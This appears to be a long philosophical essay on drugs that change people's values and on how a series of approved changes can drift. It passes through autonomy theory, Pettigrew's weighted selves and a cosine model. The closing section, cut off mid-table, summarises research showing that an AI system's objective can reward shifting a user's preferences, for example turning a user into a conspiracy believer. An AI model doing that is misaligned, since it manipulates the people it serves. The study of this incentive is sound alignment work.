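Critics also asked Frankfurt why a second-order desire should have any special authority. If it needs approval from a third-order desire, that one needs approval too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first appealed to a person's decisive commitments and later to her "satisfaction" with her motives, by which he meant an absence of restlessness or resistance. That answer works badly for SSRIs, because a drug that makes someone less restless in general could make her satisfied, in this sense, with almost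 any motive.

Other theories of autonomy look at how a person reaches her attitudes. On one, she governs herself only if her motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. On another, she must be able to evaluate her motives against her other beliefs and desires, and change any that fail this test. Mancini does poorly on both, since losing his house gave him an excellent reason to stop and he carried on. Ruth would probably do well. If a friend told her that the choir was about to close without her, she could think about it and might go back.

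These theories give a useful test, which is whether Ruth can still change her mind when she has good reason to. This is more useful than asking whether a drug has affected her judgement, because panic, depression and hunger affect it too, so her judgement at 38 wasn't neutral either. Emotional blunting could be a problem even if she passes the test. If missing choir no longer hurts, she may be able to reconsider but never have the feeling that would prompt her to.

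### Gamblers, dieters and people who feel numb

The main cases differ in when people approve.

| Change | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling and other urges on a dopamine agonist | Agreed to treatment, often without hearing about the urges | Some see nothing wrong, others fight the urge | Usually disown it, often with shame |
| Quieter food craving on a GLP-1 drug | Wanted it | Mostly welcome it | Hardly studied |
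| Emotional blunting on an SSRI | Wanted relief, rarely heard about numbness | Often welcome it in a crisis and resent it in remission | Hardly studied |

Some of the people Elliott interviewed drastically changed their view of their behavior after they stopped taking a drug. Vicki Dillon, a nurse who took ropinirole for Parkinson's, said that while on it she couldn't resist her urges but also didn't care. Now that she is off the drug, she can barely watch a documentary about that time and says the person in it isn't her. People who agree to talk to a writer about such a period are probably more likely than others to disown it, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these reversals are.

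Many patients object while they are still on the drug. Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, surveyed 43 Swedish patients whose compulsive behaviour had begun or worsened during treatment. 56% had noticed a link with their medication themselves, and about half had told the clinic. All 43 had reported symptoms on an earlier questionnaire, so the survey probably missed patients who didn't recognise their symptoms, and the true share who notice the link may be lower.

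Tayim, Panicker and colleagues interviewed nine people with Parkinson's for *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* (2024). One man who had developed new sexual interests described having to fight with himself before he went into a massage parlour. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, while Mancini was closer to the willing one. Drugs of this kind seem to change what all these patients want, but only some patients' judgement of what they want.

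People who take a drug that reduces food craving usually get what they asked for. In *A qualitative study of the mental health outcomes in people being treated*, participants taking GLP-1 drugs were very positive about their reduced appetite, which they had hoped for. The review *What Are the Experiences, Views and Perceptions of Patients, Carers and Clinicians* describes an interview study of tirzepatide for type 2 diabetes in which 96% of participants were willing to continue taking the drug and all would recommend it.

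Chong, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, interviewed 16 people who were still losing weight and 15 whose weight had levelled off. Many in both groups found it a relief to think less about food. In the second group, five said their hunger had partly returned, and some missed the pleasure of eating. One said toast tasted like cardboard. Complaints like this were more common among people with nausea, but some people without nausea enjoyed food more because they ate slowly. The two groups were different people, so the study can't show how any one person's opinion changed.

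Asking people what they think after they stop taking the drug would be especially useful here. If someone is hungry again and still thinks she was better off with less appetite, the drug is no longer influencing her judgment. Many people could answer, since the review *Miracle and/or Minefield?* reports that 46% to 65% stop within a year. But it found no good data on what happens to their thoughts about food afterwards, let alone on whether they still approve of the change.

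De las Cuevas points out that patients' opinions of emotional blunting from SSRIs can change as they recover, although people with a history of severe anxiety may continue to value it as protection. He draws mainly on patients' accounts, and a study that asked the same people repeatedly would be better evidence. Still, the pattern makes sense without any change in values, just as someone with a broken arm can be glad of a plaster cast in March and sick of it by June.

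### What approval can establish at each time

Approval before treatment gives a doctor permission to start, and it shows that the patient wanted the effects she had heard about. It can't cover effects that nobody mentioned. In the Swedish survey, only a third of patients had heard about compulsive behaviour when they started treatment, and antidepressant users rarely hear about numbness. The same problem could arise with GLP-1 drugs, because a patient's request for less appetite doesn't cover a loss of sexual desire. *Clinical review of how glucagon-like peptide-1 agonist obesity medications decrease sexual desire* argues that the drugs may weaken desires besides hunger, though research on this is limited.

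During treatment, people know what the change is like, which they could only guess at before. But the drug itself may be causing their approval. Selective approval is one sign that it isn't. The patients who liked having fewer thoughts about food but complained about cardboard toast could still criticise the drug's effects. "Hannah", a psychology professor in Elliott's article who took pramipexole for depression and anxiety, could too. She couldn't bring herself to go outside without a hat, and she remembers arguing with herself about it. If Ruth approved of every change since 38, that would be slightly more worrying than if she missed the choir and was glad about the rest.

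After stopping a drug, a person can compare both states without it in her system. Her judgment still shouldn't be treated as final, because withdrawal or returning illness can distort it, and so can the way things turned out. Mancini looked back on his gambling after it had cost him most of his retirement savings. If he had won, he might remember those two years more fondly. People also stop for different reasons, and those who stop because they dislike a drug will rate it lower than those who stop because they lost their insurance.

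Since these judgments can be wrong in different ways, agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one alone, but they could still share a mistake. Some philosophers hold that a person needs self-respect to form a point of view that is really her own, and that other people can damage that self-respect. The review of GLP-1 drugs and sexual desire cites surveys in which the share of women reporting discrimination over their weight or height rose from 10% in 1995–1996 to 15.5% in 2004–2006. A woman who has absorbed the contempt behind such discrimination might approve of a smaller appetite before, during and after treatment for reasons she would reject if she respected herself more.

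### Finding yourself or making yourself

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who became confident and sociable on Prozac, an SSRI. Months after stopping the drug, she told him that she was not herself. She had been that way for nearly her whole life, so it was odd for her to think that the drug had revealed who she was. But she was off Prozac when she said this, so she wasn't speaking under its influence, although returning depression may have influenced her.

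In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, feared that drugs could separate feelings of happiness from what people do and experience. Someone might feel content without having anything to be content about, and she could no longer judge from her moods how her life was going. The Council called this "fraudulent happiness". But it conceded that the drugs would probably greatly benefit people with chronic depression by repairing their capacity for a fitting emotional life.

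That concession covers a lot of actual prescribing, because depression itself separates feelings from events. The Council stressed the risk of too much happiness, but the evidence on SSRIs suggests a different problem. Patients who feel numb usually complain of feeling too little about things that deserve a reaction, such as a friend's wedding or a parent's illness. The Council's principle that feelings should fit their causes still gives a reason to care about this blunting, even when the patient doesn't mind it.

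The philosopher David DeGrazia defended such drugs in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). He imagined a woman who takes Prozac to become more outgoing, not to treat an illness. He argued that she can be authentic because she is changing in line with her own values, and people partly create themselves rather than having a finished self to match.

Some of Elliott's interviews support DeGrazia against the idea that drugs reveal a true self. On pramipexole, Hannah painted for more than 18 hours a day and won praise from critics, but she also picked fights in bars and insulted her friends. She believes that "the darkness came from the pill" but that the light was always hers. Jackie Christensen, who took the drug for Parkinson's, felt that her writing and painting were part of her, while her gambling felt like something taking over her body. But Hannah lost all wish to paint once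 she was off the drug, so her painting seems to have depended on it as much as her fighting did. She calls the painting hers because she values it, and that endorsement is little evidence of what was in her all along.

DeGrazia's argument works best when someone chooses the change, as his imagined woman does. Ruth chose to panic less, and any loss of interest in singing was a side effect. She could endorse that loss afterwards by deciding that she likes quiet evenings, but that again relies on her approval during treatment. The Council would also ask whether singing still deserves her enthusiasm, which endorsement theories leave out. If it does, she loses something valuable by caring less about it, even if she approves.

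### Self-control, or no need for it

Critics of GLP-1 drugs often call them an easy way out. The complaint is better put in terms of Aristotle's distinction between the continent person, who has bad desires and resists them, and the temperate person, who doesn't have them. He considered temperance the better condition, and a drug that removes the desire to overeat might seem to offer it.

Ryan and Savulescu (2025), in *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy*, argue that this makes semaglutide especially good for autonomy. Antabuse makes alcoholics sick if they drink, but they may want a drink as much as ever. Semaglutide weakens the desire itself and frees up attention for other goals, so in a way people can choose what to desire. Ryan and Savulescu also reject the claim that taking it is lazy, since users still have to watch their diet, exercise and put up with side effects.

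That answers the charge of laziness better than the charge that the drug replaces moral training. For Aristotle, temperate people have trained their desires over many years to agree with reason. An essay at Law & Liberty argues that treating desire as a fault in the brain draws people away from examining themselves. Tooming, in *The risks of erasing our desire with Ozempic*, would prefer people to reshape their desires through imagination. Jordan, in *The Obesity Market*, also starts from Aristotle but concludes that the drugs can be an opportunity to practise temperance.

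The interviews by Chong and colleagues give Jordan some support. One person whose weight had levelled off described telling herself "no, no, you don't want it". The drug had weakened temptation enough for her to resist it. She had in effect gone from having little desire to controlling a moderate one, which is continence. This could be useful practice for anyone who later stops the drug, though nobody has shown that the practice lasts.

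The critics are right that a drug can't supply the understanding that Aristotle thought temperance required. But a naturally thin person with a small appetite may not have it either, and nobody tells her to become hungrier so that she can practise temperance. Their argument is a reason not to praise people for an appetite they didn't train, whether it came from their genes or an injection, but it isn't a strong reason to refuse the injection.

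Aristotle also described the opposite fault, which translators call insensibility, of taking less pleasure in food, drink and sex than one should. He thought hardly anyone had it. A high dose of a GLP-1 drug might occasionally produce something like it. *GLP-1 psychological side effects* (Sabet-Sharghi, 2025), a psychiatrist's account without data, describes patients who feel "less alive" and lose enthusiasm for company or creative work. Ryan and Savulescu's point about choosing one's desires fails for these patients, because they chose to lose one desire but also lost others.

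Jesudason's *Appetite apocalypse* (2026) extends the worry to politics and asks whether suppressing appetites might also weaken the hunger for freedom or justice. In the abstract of *Suppressing appetites, doping virtue?* (2026), the paper behind that article, he suggests that authoritarians might welcome a more docile population, as might environmental activists who want economies to shrink. Ruth's lapsed membership of the tenants' campaign would fit this worry. But wanting justice is like hunger only by analogy, and no trial has tested whether these drugs affect it. The one long trial of motivation found that people on semaglutide became more willing to work for large rewards. For now, his worry is speculation about drugs that someone might design later.

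### Choosing for a person with different values

Suppose Ruth had known at 43 that the injection might change her values. The usual advice is to choose the option that best serves what you value, but her values depend on which option she picks.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), compares such choices to an offer to become a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will have a vampire's preferences. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but their preferences changed when they became vampires too. Paul suggests choosing based on whether you want to find out who you would become. Medicines are usually an easier case because people can stop taking them and report back, as Tess and Mancini did, whereas vampires can't become human again.

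In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asks whether a person's past desires still give him reasons to act. A man once wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Now he has no interest in poetry, and it seems odd to say that he should write poems anyway. Parfit also imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his inherited land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Many readers feel that she should keep the promise.

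The distinction between desires that depend on their own survival and those that don't applies to Ruth. She wanted to sing on Thursdays because she loved it, and if she stops loving it, she loses most of her reason to sing. But she wanted tenants to be treated fairly whether or not she would still care about them at 48. Her earlier self therefore has a stronger complaint about the campaign than about the choir.

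Richard Pettigrew's approach gives every self a say. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he explains that he came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present one making decisions for them all. It may give its own values a bit more weight, but it owes something to future selves, who have to live with the decision, and to past selves if they made sacrifices. In his 2019 book of the same title he works with a weighted average:

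$$V = w_{\text{past}}U_{\text{past}} + w_{\text{present}}U_{\text{present}} + w_{\text{future}}U_{\text{future}}$$

Each *U* is the value that one self gives to an option, and the weights *w* add up to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the injection would certainly make Ruth healthier and less interested in company. Each self scores her life with and without the injection out of 10. Past Ruth, who gave up years of evenings to build the choir, gives 3 with it and 8 without it. Present Ruth gives 5 with it and 6 without it. Future Ruth would give 9 if she had taken the drug, because she would be healthy and wouldn't miss the company, and 5 if she had declined it, because she would be worried about diabetes.

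| Weights (past, present, future) | Take the injection | Decline it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | Decline |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | Decline |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | Take |

The last two sets of weights both fit Pettigrew's guidance, yet moving a tenth of the total weight from past to future reverses the answer. He accepts that his principles allow many different weightings. The scores are also a problem, because the method assumes that a 9 means the same to each self. If the drug made future Ruth easier to please, so that her 9 was worth only 7 on present Ruth's scale, the last row would come to 5.6 for taking the drug and 5.8 for declining, so she should decline.

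A large change in values is far from certain, which makes the choice easier. Suppose all three selves would score the healthier life at 9 if the injection didn't change Ruth's interest in company. With the middle set of weights, she should take it unless the chance of losing that interest is above about 90%. Even if only past Ruth counted, taking it would be better as long as the chance was below one in six. The scores are invented, but if the side effect is rare, she may not have to decide how to weight her three selves. Someone considering a dopamine agonist can't rely on this, because compulsive behaviour is common on those drugs.

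The method also has trouble with Mancini. Had he known in advance that pramipexole would turn him into a contented gambler, the gambler's high score would have counted in favour of taking it. Pettigrew could reply that Mancini's later self, who had stopped the drug, also counts and would score those years very low. But that self exists only if he stops. If someone took a drug for life and it made him approve of its effects, the drug would score better the more fully he approved. Avoiding this would require a rule about which selves should count, based on how they came to have their values, and no choice of weights can supply that rule.

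## How can changes that were each approved add up to values nobody chose?

Pettigrew's weighted average suits someone who sits down once and compares whole lives. Ruth instead made one decision about panic at 38 and another about blood sugar at 43. Both were sensible, but a series of sensible decisions can add up to a change she would have refused if offered it all at once.

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Gandhi would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But suppose the pill only makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He still wouldn't hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the million to charity, so he takes the pill and is then offered the same deal again.

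Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would happily go down to 95% but no further. After five pills, however, it is 95%-Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth, and he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. At 90% he would be comfortable at 85%, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi. If each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, he loses half of it after 69 pills. Yet it seems silly to turn down the first million dollars, since 99%-Gandhi would behave almost exactly like the original.

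### The self-torturer

People can also end up badly off in this way when their values stay the same. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that passes electric current through his body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it, the dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Each week it seems reasonable to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would return all the money to have the device turned off, as White (2017) puts the case.

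The self-torturer hates where he ends up, while the murderous Gandhi is content, and Ruth could be like either of them. The woman who took tirzepatide was more like the self-torturer. She noticed how flat she had become only after four weeks off the drug, and she disliked the change as soon as she could compare. If Ruth's standards have also changed, a comparison might not bother her.

Some philosophers think the self-torturer poses no real puzzle, and Budolfson (2024) sets out their reply in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. They argue that each extra $10,000 matters less as the man gets richer, while the pain keeps growing, so at some setting the next step must do him more harm than good, whether or not he can feel the difference. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution. Since nobody can locate the self-torturer's best stopping point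 in advance, Budolfson advises continuing until you can tell you have passed it, and then stopping.

That is good advice for the self-torturer, who will overshoot a little, but it would be terrible for Gandhi. He judges each new position by the standards he has once he reaches it, so he never concludes that he has gone too far.

Another reply, from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, fits Ruth's Sunday dinners well. They describe vague projects, such as writing a book, in which no single action is necessary but the project fails if you skip every action you would rather skip. Friendship works the same way, and a person can let one lapse without deciding to. On their view, Ruth needn't follow a strict plan as long as she cooks on enough of the Sundays when she would rather not.

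### Four routes to the same result

With medicines, this kind of drift could happen in four ways, and any one of them would be enough.

Each change may also change the person who judges the next one. When Ruth considered the injection at 43, she judged it by what she cared about after five years on an SSRI. If the SSRI had made her mind less about missing her friends, a further loss of company would have seemed minor. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

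Drift could also happen without any change in a person's standards, if some side effects were never part of the decision. When Ruth weighed her panic attacks against the side effects her doctor mentioned, she didn't consider the choir. Better information would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if her standards had changed.

Drugs may also interact, so that two together do something neither does alone. Researchers who test each drug separately would miss this. Some people in the weight-loss trials of semaglutide were already on antidepressants. *Obese patients taking antidepressants lost weight on semaglutide*, in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, reports that between 97.6% and 100% of those who took both had an adverse event, compared with 86.7% to 95.3% of those on semaglutide without an antidepressant. But people on antidepressants also reported more adverse events on placebo,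 so this is little evidence of an interaction. The comparison covers weight and adverse events, so it wouldn't show whether anyone had lost interest in singing.

Finally, people tend to undo the changes that bother them and keep the rest. Suppose ten side effects alter someone's interests, and five of them also make her less inclined to reverse them. If she reverses four of the other five, which bother her, six remain, and she doesn't mind five of those. Nobody has to intend this result, since people are more likely to keep taking a drug that makes them placid about its effects than one that makes them restless.

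### A model with angles

A simple model shows how the first of these routes works. Treat a person's values as an arrow, whose direction represents the balance of her concerns. She rates a future self by the cosine of the angle θ between their arrows. The rating is 1 if they have the same values and 0 if the arrows are at right angles, so by her present standards the change costs her

$$L = 1 - \cos\theta$$

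Suppose that each drug turns her values by 10 degrees and brings a fixed benefit, such as better health, worth 0.02. The loss is 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015, so she accepts. The next drug turns her values by another 10 degrees. Measuring from her new values, she again sees a loss of 0.015 and a benefit of 0.02, though her first self would judge that trade very differently.

| Drugs taken | Angle from the start | Loss, as the first self sees it | Total benefit | Net result for the first self |
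|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 0.015 | 0.02 | +0.005 |
| 2 | 20° | 0.060 | 0.04 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 30° | 0.134 | 0.06 | −0.074 |
| 5 | 50° | 0.357 | 0.10 | −0.257 |
| 9 | 90° | 1.000 | 0.18 | −0.820 |

After nine drugs, the first self counts a loss of 1 against a total benefit of 0.18. She would have refused the nine drugs as a package and would have stopped after one, even though each of the nine decisions was correct by the standards of the self who made it.

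The numbers are invented, but the reason behind the result is more general. For small angles, measured in radians,

$$1 - \cos\theta \approx \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

so a step half as large costs a quarter as much. If a total turn of Θ happens in *n* equal steps, the losses that the successive selves see add up to about

$$n \cdot \frac{(\Theta/n)^2}{2} = \frac{\Theta^2}{2n}$$

With nine steps of 10 degrees, the sum is 0.14. With ninety steps of one degree, it is only 0.014, although the final self is just as far from the first. If the steps are small enough, someone will take all of them in return for almost any benefit.

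The square appears because people rate their own present values highest. A smooth rating is almost flat near its peak, like the top of a hill, so a small change in any direction lowers it very little. After each change, the person rates her new values highest, so the next small change also lowers the rating very little. This doesn't depend on using cosines, since any smooth rating that peaks at the person's current values will normally behave the same way.

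### When the argument fails

Some commitments have a sharp peak rather than a smooth one. If Gandhi thought that any weakening of his pacifism was a betrayal, and that a weakening twice as large was twice as bad, splitting the change into small steps would not make it more acceptable to him. Nine steps of 10 degrees would be as bad in total as one of 90, and he would refuse the first pill. Few people think this way about choir practice, though a strict vegetarian might about meat.

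The argument also fails if the drugs push in different directions. Suppose each one turns Ruth's values 10 degrees to the left or to the right at random. Left and right turns tend to cancel, and the expected loss after nine drugs is

$$1 - (\cos 10^\circ)^9 \approx 0.13$$

which is less than the benefit of 0.18. In about 82% of cases she ends up within 30 degrees of where she began, and her first self would be satisfied with the bargain. The loss is also 0.13 if each drug alters a different concern, unrelated to the others, so that nothing cancels but nothing builds up in one direction either.

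However, drift can be a problem even if the turns don't all go the same way. If each drug has a 62% chance of turning Ruth's values to the left, the expected loss slightly exceeds the benefit. Our tendency to keep changes that don't bother us could also push values in one direction, even if the drugs themselves don't. Suppose the turns are random, but Ruth always keeps those to the left because they make her less inclined to undo them. She undoes half of the turns to the right by stopping the drug, and loses its benefit. The expected loss is then 0.16 and the expected benefit is 0.135, so the series is no longer worthwhile.

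If each drug's effect on a person's values ends when she stops taking it, only the drugs she is taking now matter. Someone who takes nine drugs in succession, one at a time, never has values more than 10 degrees from where they started. If the two drugs Ruth takes shift her values in the same direction, then judged by her original values, the loss is 0.06 and the benefit is 0.04. That gives her a reason to object, but it is hardly a catastrophe.

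Looking ahead limits drift too. Suppose that all nine offers are known in advance, that a refusal ends the series, and that each self can predict what the later ones will do. The eighth self knows that the ninth will accept the last drug. If the eighth accepts as well, she will end up 20 degrees away from her own values, so she refuses. The seventh can safely accept, because she knows the eighth will refuse. The same reasoning, carried back to the first offer, has Ruth take the first drug and refuse the second, which is what her first self wanted. But with ten offers, it has her refuse the first drug, even though she would be better off taking it if she could be sure of stopping there.

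### Do real drugs push the same way?

SSRIs and GLP-1 drugs are the pair whose effects most plausibly add up, because both can weaken the pull of some rewards. But their effects overlap only partly. Depressed patients became more outgoing on paroxetine, and in one trial semaglutide made people more willing to work for large rewards. Dopamine agonists push hard in the opposite direction, towards stronger urges.

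Studies don't show that GLP-1 drugs consistently improve or worsen mood either. A meta-analysis, *Risk of Depression With Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 (GLP-1) Receptor Agonists*, found no clear difference in new depression between people with diabetes on these drugs and those on other diabetes medicines (hazard ratio 1.05, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.14), though results varied widely between studies. *Atypical depression*, a review, describes a small improvement in depressive symptoms on GLP-1 drugs. Ndiulor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Baseline Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Newly Documented Depression*, found modestly more new diagnoses among users on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, but they warn against concluding that the drugs caused them.

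Demand could lead the drugs to change people in a similar direction, even if their chemistry doesn't. People mostly ask doctors to relieve fear, pain and unwanted cravings, and rarely to increase them. Over a lifetime, this might favour medicines that leave people calmer and less driven. Stimulants are a large exception, since people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often take them to get more done.

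Many of the effects seem to fade when people lower the dose or stop taking the drug, which is somewhat reassuring, though the evidence is thin for SSRIs and GLP-1 drugs. But this reversibility doesn't limit drift in people who take the drugs for years without a break.

So no known set of medicines fits the strong version of the argument, in which nine drugs all push what people want in the same direction and the effects last. A weaker version, in which two or three long-term drugs have partly overlapping effects, is plausible but untested.

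### How many people take several at once

Many people take both an antidepressant and a GLP-1 drug. HealthDay's *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use Increases Likelihood of Antidepressant Prescription* (2024) reports on a 10% sample of Australian prescription records. In 2022, 34% of the people in the sample who received a GLP-1 drug also received an antidepressant (8,495 of 24,783), compared with 21% of the whole sample. If the share were the same in the US, about 4% of adults there, or some ten million people, would take both. That is double the estimate based on assuming that taking one drug is unrelated to taking the other. The 4% figure may be too high, because Australia's drug subsidy scheme covered GLP-1 drugs only for diabetes, while American users include many healthier people who want to lose weight.

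Combinations of psychiatric drugs are also becoming more common. Trilliant Health's *Behavioral health polypharmacy is growing most among young adults* (2026), a company analysis, found that 10.9% of US behavioural health patients were prescribed drugs from three or more classes in 2024, up from 8.9% in 2018. An SSRI with a stimulant had become the second most common pair, and those two drugs might well have opposite effects on motivation.

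The share of young Americans taking more than one psychiatric drug rose from 1.8% to 3.3% over about two decades, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *Psychotropic polypharmacy in youth*. The association gives the age range as 6 to 34, but Penn Medicine, where the lead researcher works, gives 6 to 24. About one in four of those on any psychiatric drug had a potential contraindication or major interaction. *Antidepressant prescription patterns and CNS polypharmacy with antidepressants* reports that 62.1% of young people on antidepressants in Sweden in 2013 also received another class of drug that acts on the central nervous system, up from 52.4% in 2006. The additional drugs were most often for anxiety or sleep.

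One drug could lead to the next, for example if a GLP-1 drug left people emotionally flat and their doctors then prescribed an antidepressant. HealthDay's headline suggests something like this. Alfonso Arvez, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Sequence Symmetry Analysis of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Neuropsychiatric Conditions*, tested this with the same kind of Australian records, by looking at which drug people started first among those who started both within a year. If GLP-1 drugs were leading to antidepressant prescriptions, more people should have started the GLP-1 drug first. Instead, after adjustment for trends in prescribing, 85 people started the GLP-1 drug first for every 100 who started the antidepressant first (95% interval 76 to 94).

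Alfonso Arvez and colleagues suggest that GLP-1 drugs may improve mood. Alternatively, some antidepressants cause weight gain, which can worsen diabetes and lead to a GLP-1 prescription. Either way, the result counts against the idea that GLP-1 drugs commonly lead to antidepressant prescriptions, though it doesn't rule this out in a minority of patients.

All of these studies count prescriptions, so they can show how many people are in Ruth's position but not whether their values have changed. A direct test of drift would need to measure what people cared about before the first drug and again after each later one, and none of these studies did that.

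### Fences and check-ups

Alexander suggests that Gandhi should take five pills and bind himself to stop. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary place that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could have chosen another number, but once he has agreed to stop at five, taking a sixth pill means giving up the only limit he has. After five pills, 95%-Gandhi would love to move the fence to 90%, so the commitment has to be hard to break.

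Binding yourself in advance is called precommitment. Odysseus, the classic case, had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives everyday examples, such as a pension plan with a penalty for early withdrawals or a promise to a concerned friend. It also describes a gentler approach from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that a rational person sticks to a plan if she would later regret abandoning it. This would stop the self-torturer, who is certain to regret going on, but not Gandhi, because the murderer he becomes has no regrets.

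A fixed limit on medicines would be a bad safeguard for Ruth, because the next drug might prevent a stroke. Instead, at 38, she could have protected her concern for the tenants by setting up a monthly payment to their campaign and promising a friend not to cancel it until they had talked it over. She could still have changed her mind, but she would have had to notice that she was doing it.

Regular reviews are more flexible. For patients on both a GLP-1 drug and an SSRI, MDLinx, a news site for doctors, recommends asking whether they enjoy their usual activities less, and whether this began after they started the GLP-1 drug or raised the dose. These are good questions, and a doctor can ask them in two minutes, but they mainly catch changes that the patient can still notice and minds enough to mention.

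A review can catch slow drift only if it compares Ruth with a fixed starting point. In the angle model, someone who compares herself with who she was just before the latest drug finds a loss of 0.015 each time and never worries. If she compares herself with who she was before the first drug, and reconsiders whenever the loss passes 0.1, she will reconsider after the third drug. In practice, Ruth could write a page at 38 about what matters to her and why, and read it every year with someone who knew her then. Her friend could be useful because he hasn't taken the drugs, though he may object to the changes only because he misses the dinners.

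Ruth shouldn't be bound by the page. She may read it at 48 and decide that she was wrong about the choir. But she will have compared the two lives, which is more than she did when she renewed each prescription. If she doesn't like what she finds, she can ask her doctor about a lower dose.

### Life does this anyway

The obvious objection is that people drifted long before there were pills. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit describes a drifting person as someone who makes decisions knowingly but doesn't realise that any of them is big, and who can see only in retrospect that the series shaped her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that small commitments can lock someone into a career or a marriage without a definite decision. She adds that every choice changes us a little, and that this is part of how people change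 as they get older.

The changes can be very large. Open for Debate mentions research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Ullmann-Margalit's later paper, *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He had a child, became just as boring and was happy. Most of us wouldn't say he needed to be protected from becoming a father. Ullmann-Margalit asks who could judge whether he chose correctly, and doesn't claim to know.

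This objection shows that a change isn't bad merely because nobody chose it. But it doesn't show that drift is harmless, since Ullmann-Margalit's own examples include drug addiction and careers in crime. The father's child also justifies his new concerns. If a drug made Ruth care less about tenants, nothing about the tenants would have changed. This contrast is less clear for ageing, which can also wear down a concern without giving any reason to drop it.

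People also have more control over medicines than over ageing, which they can't pause to see what changes, as Ruth often can by trying a lower dose for a while. Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching a huge decision in small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying or teaching abroad for a term before moving there for good. From the outside this can look exactly like drifting, but the person keeps the big decision in mind throughout and can still go back.

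Drug effects also add to the changes that ordinary life brings. Suppose that ten years of ordinary life would have turned Ruth's values by 40 degrees, a loss of 0.23 by the standards she had at 38. If her medicines also turn them by 20 degrees in an unrelated direction, the loss rises only to 0.28. If they turn them 20 degrees further in the same direction, it rises to 0.50. A modest drug effect therefore matters most for people whose values were already moving in that direction, and for them it is also hardest to distinguish from growing older.

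## What would an AI do if it were built to satisfy preferences that a drug can change?

At 48, Ruth can take her time deciding how much her plans at 38 still matter, but her AI assistant has to decide in time to book something for Thursday. If she asks it about a medicine, its advice may also affect what she wants next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically and compares eight objectives an AI could have. It finds that each one either risks influencing people in ways they may not want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing.

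### A model in which the ratings can change

Engineers often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total. In an ordinary MDP the reward function never changes. The version by Carroll and colleagues, a Dynamic Reward MDP or DR-MDP, drops that assumption:

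$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of mental states the person can be in, and each mental state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The last part, the transition function, gives the probability of what comes next:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

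An action can therefore change the world, the person's ratings of it, or both. Since θ covers anything that affects those ratings, including moods and beliefs, a change in θ isn't necessarily a change in values.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach. In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at 100 and being left alone at −100. Before the change, Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he would later come to like them. Afterward, he wants it always to show him them.

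To say that the AI influenced Bob, we have to compare him with how he would otherwise have been. For this comparison, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences someone if it makes their ratings develop differently than they would under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This definition suits medicines well because it includes unintended side effects.

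Even if an engineer used an ordinary MDP and included Bob's mental state as part of the state of the world, someone would still have to decide which Bob's ratings to use for each step. The obvious choice is whichever Bob is there at the time, but that is only one of the eight objectives.

### Eight objectives

| Objective | Whose ratings count | The thought behind it |
|---|---|---|
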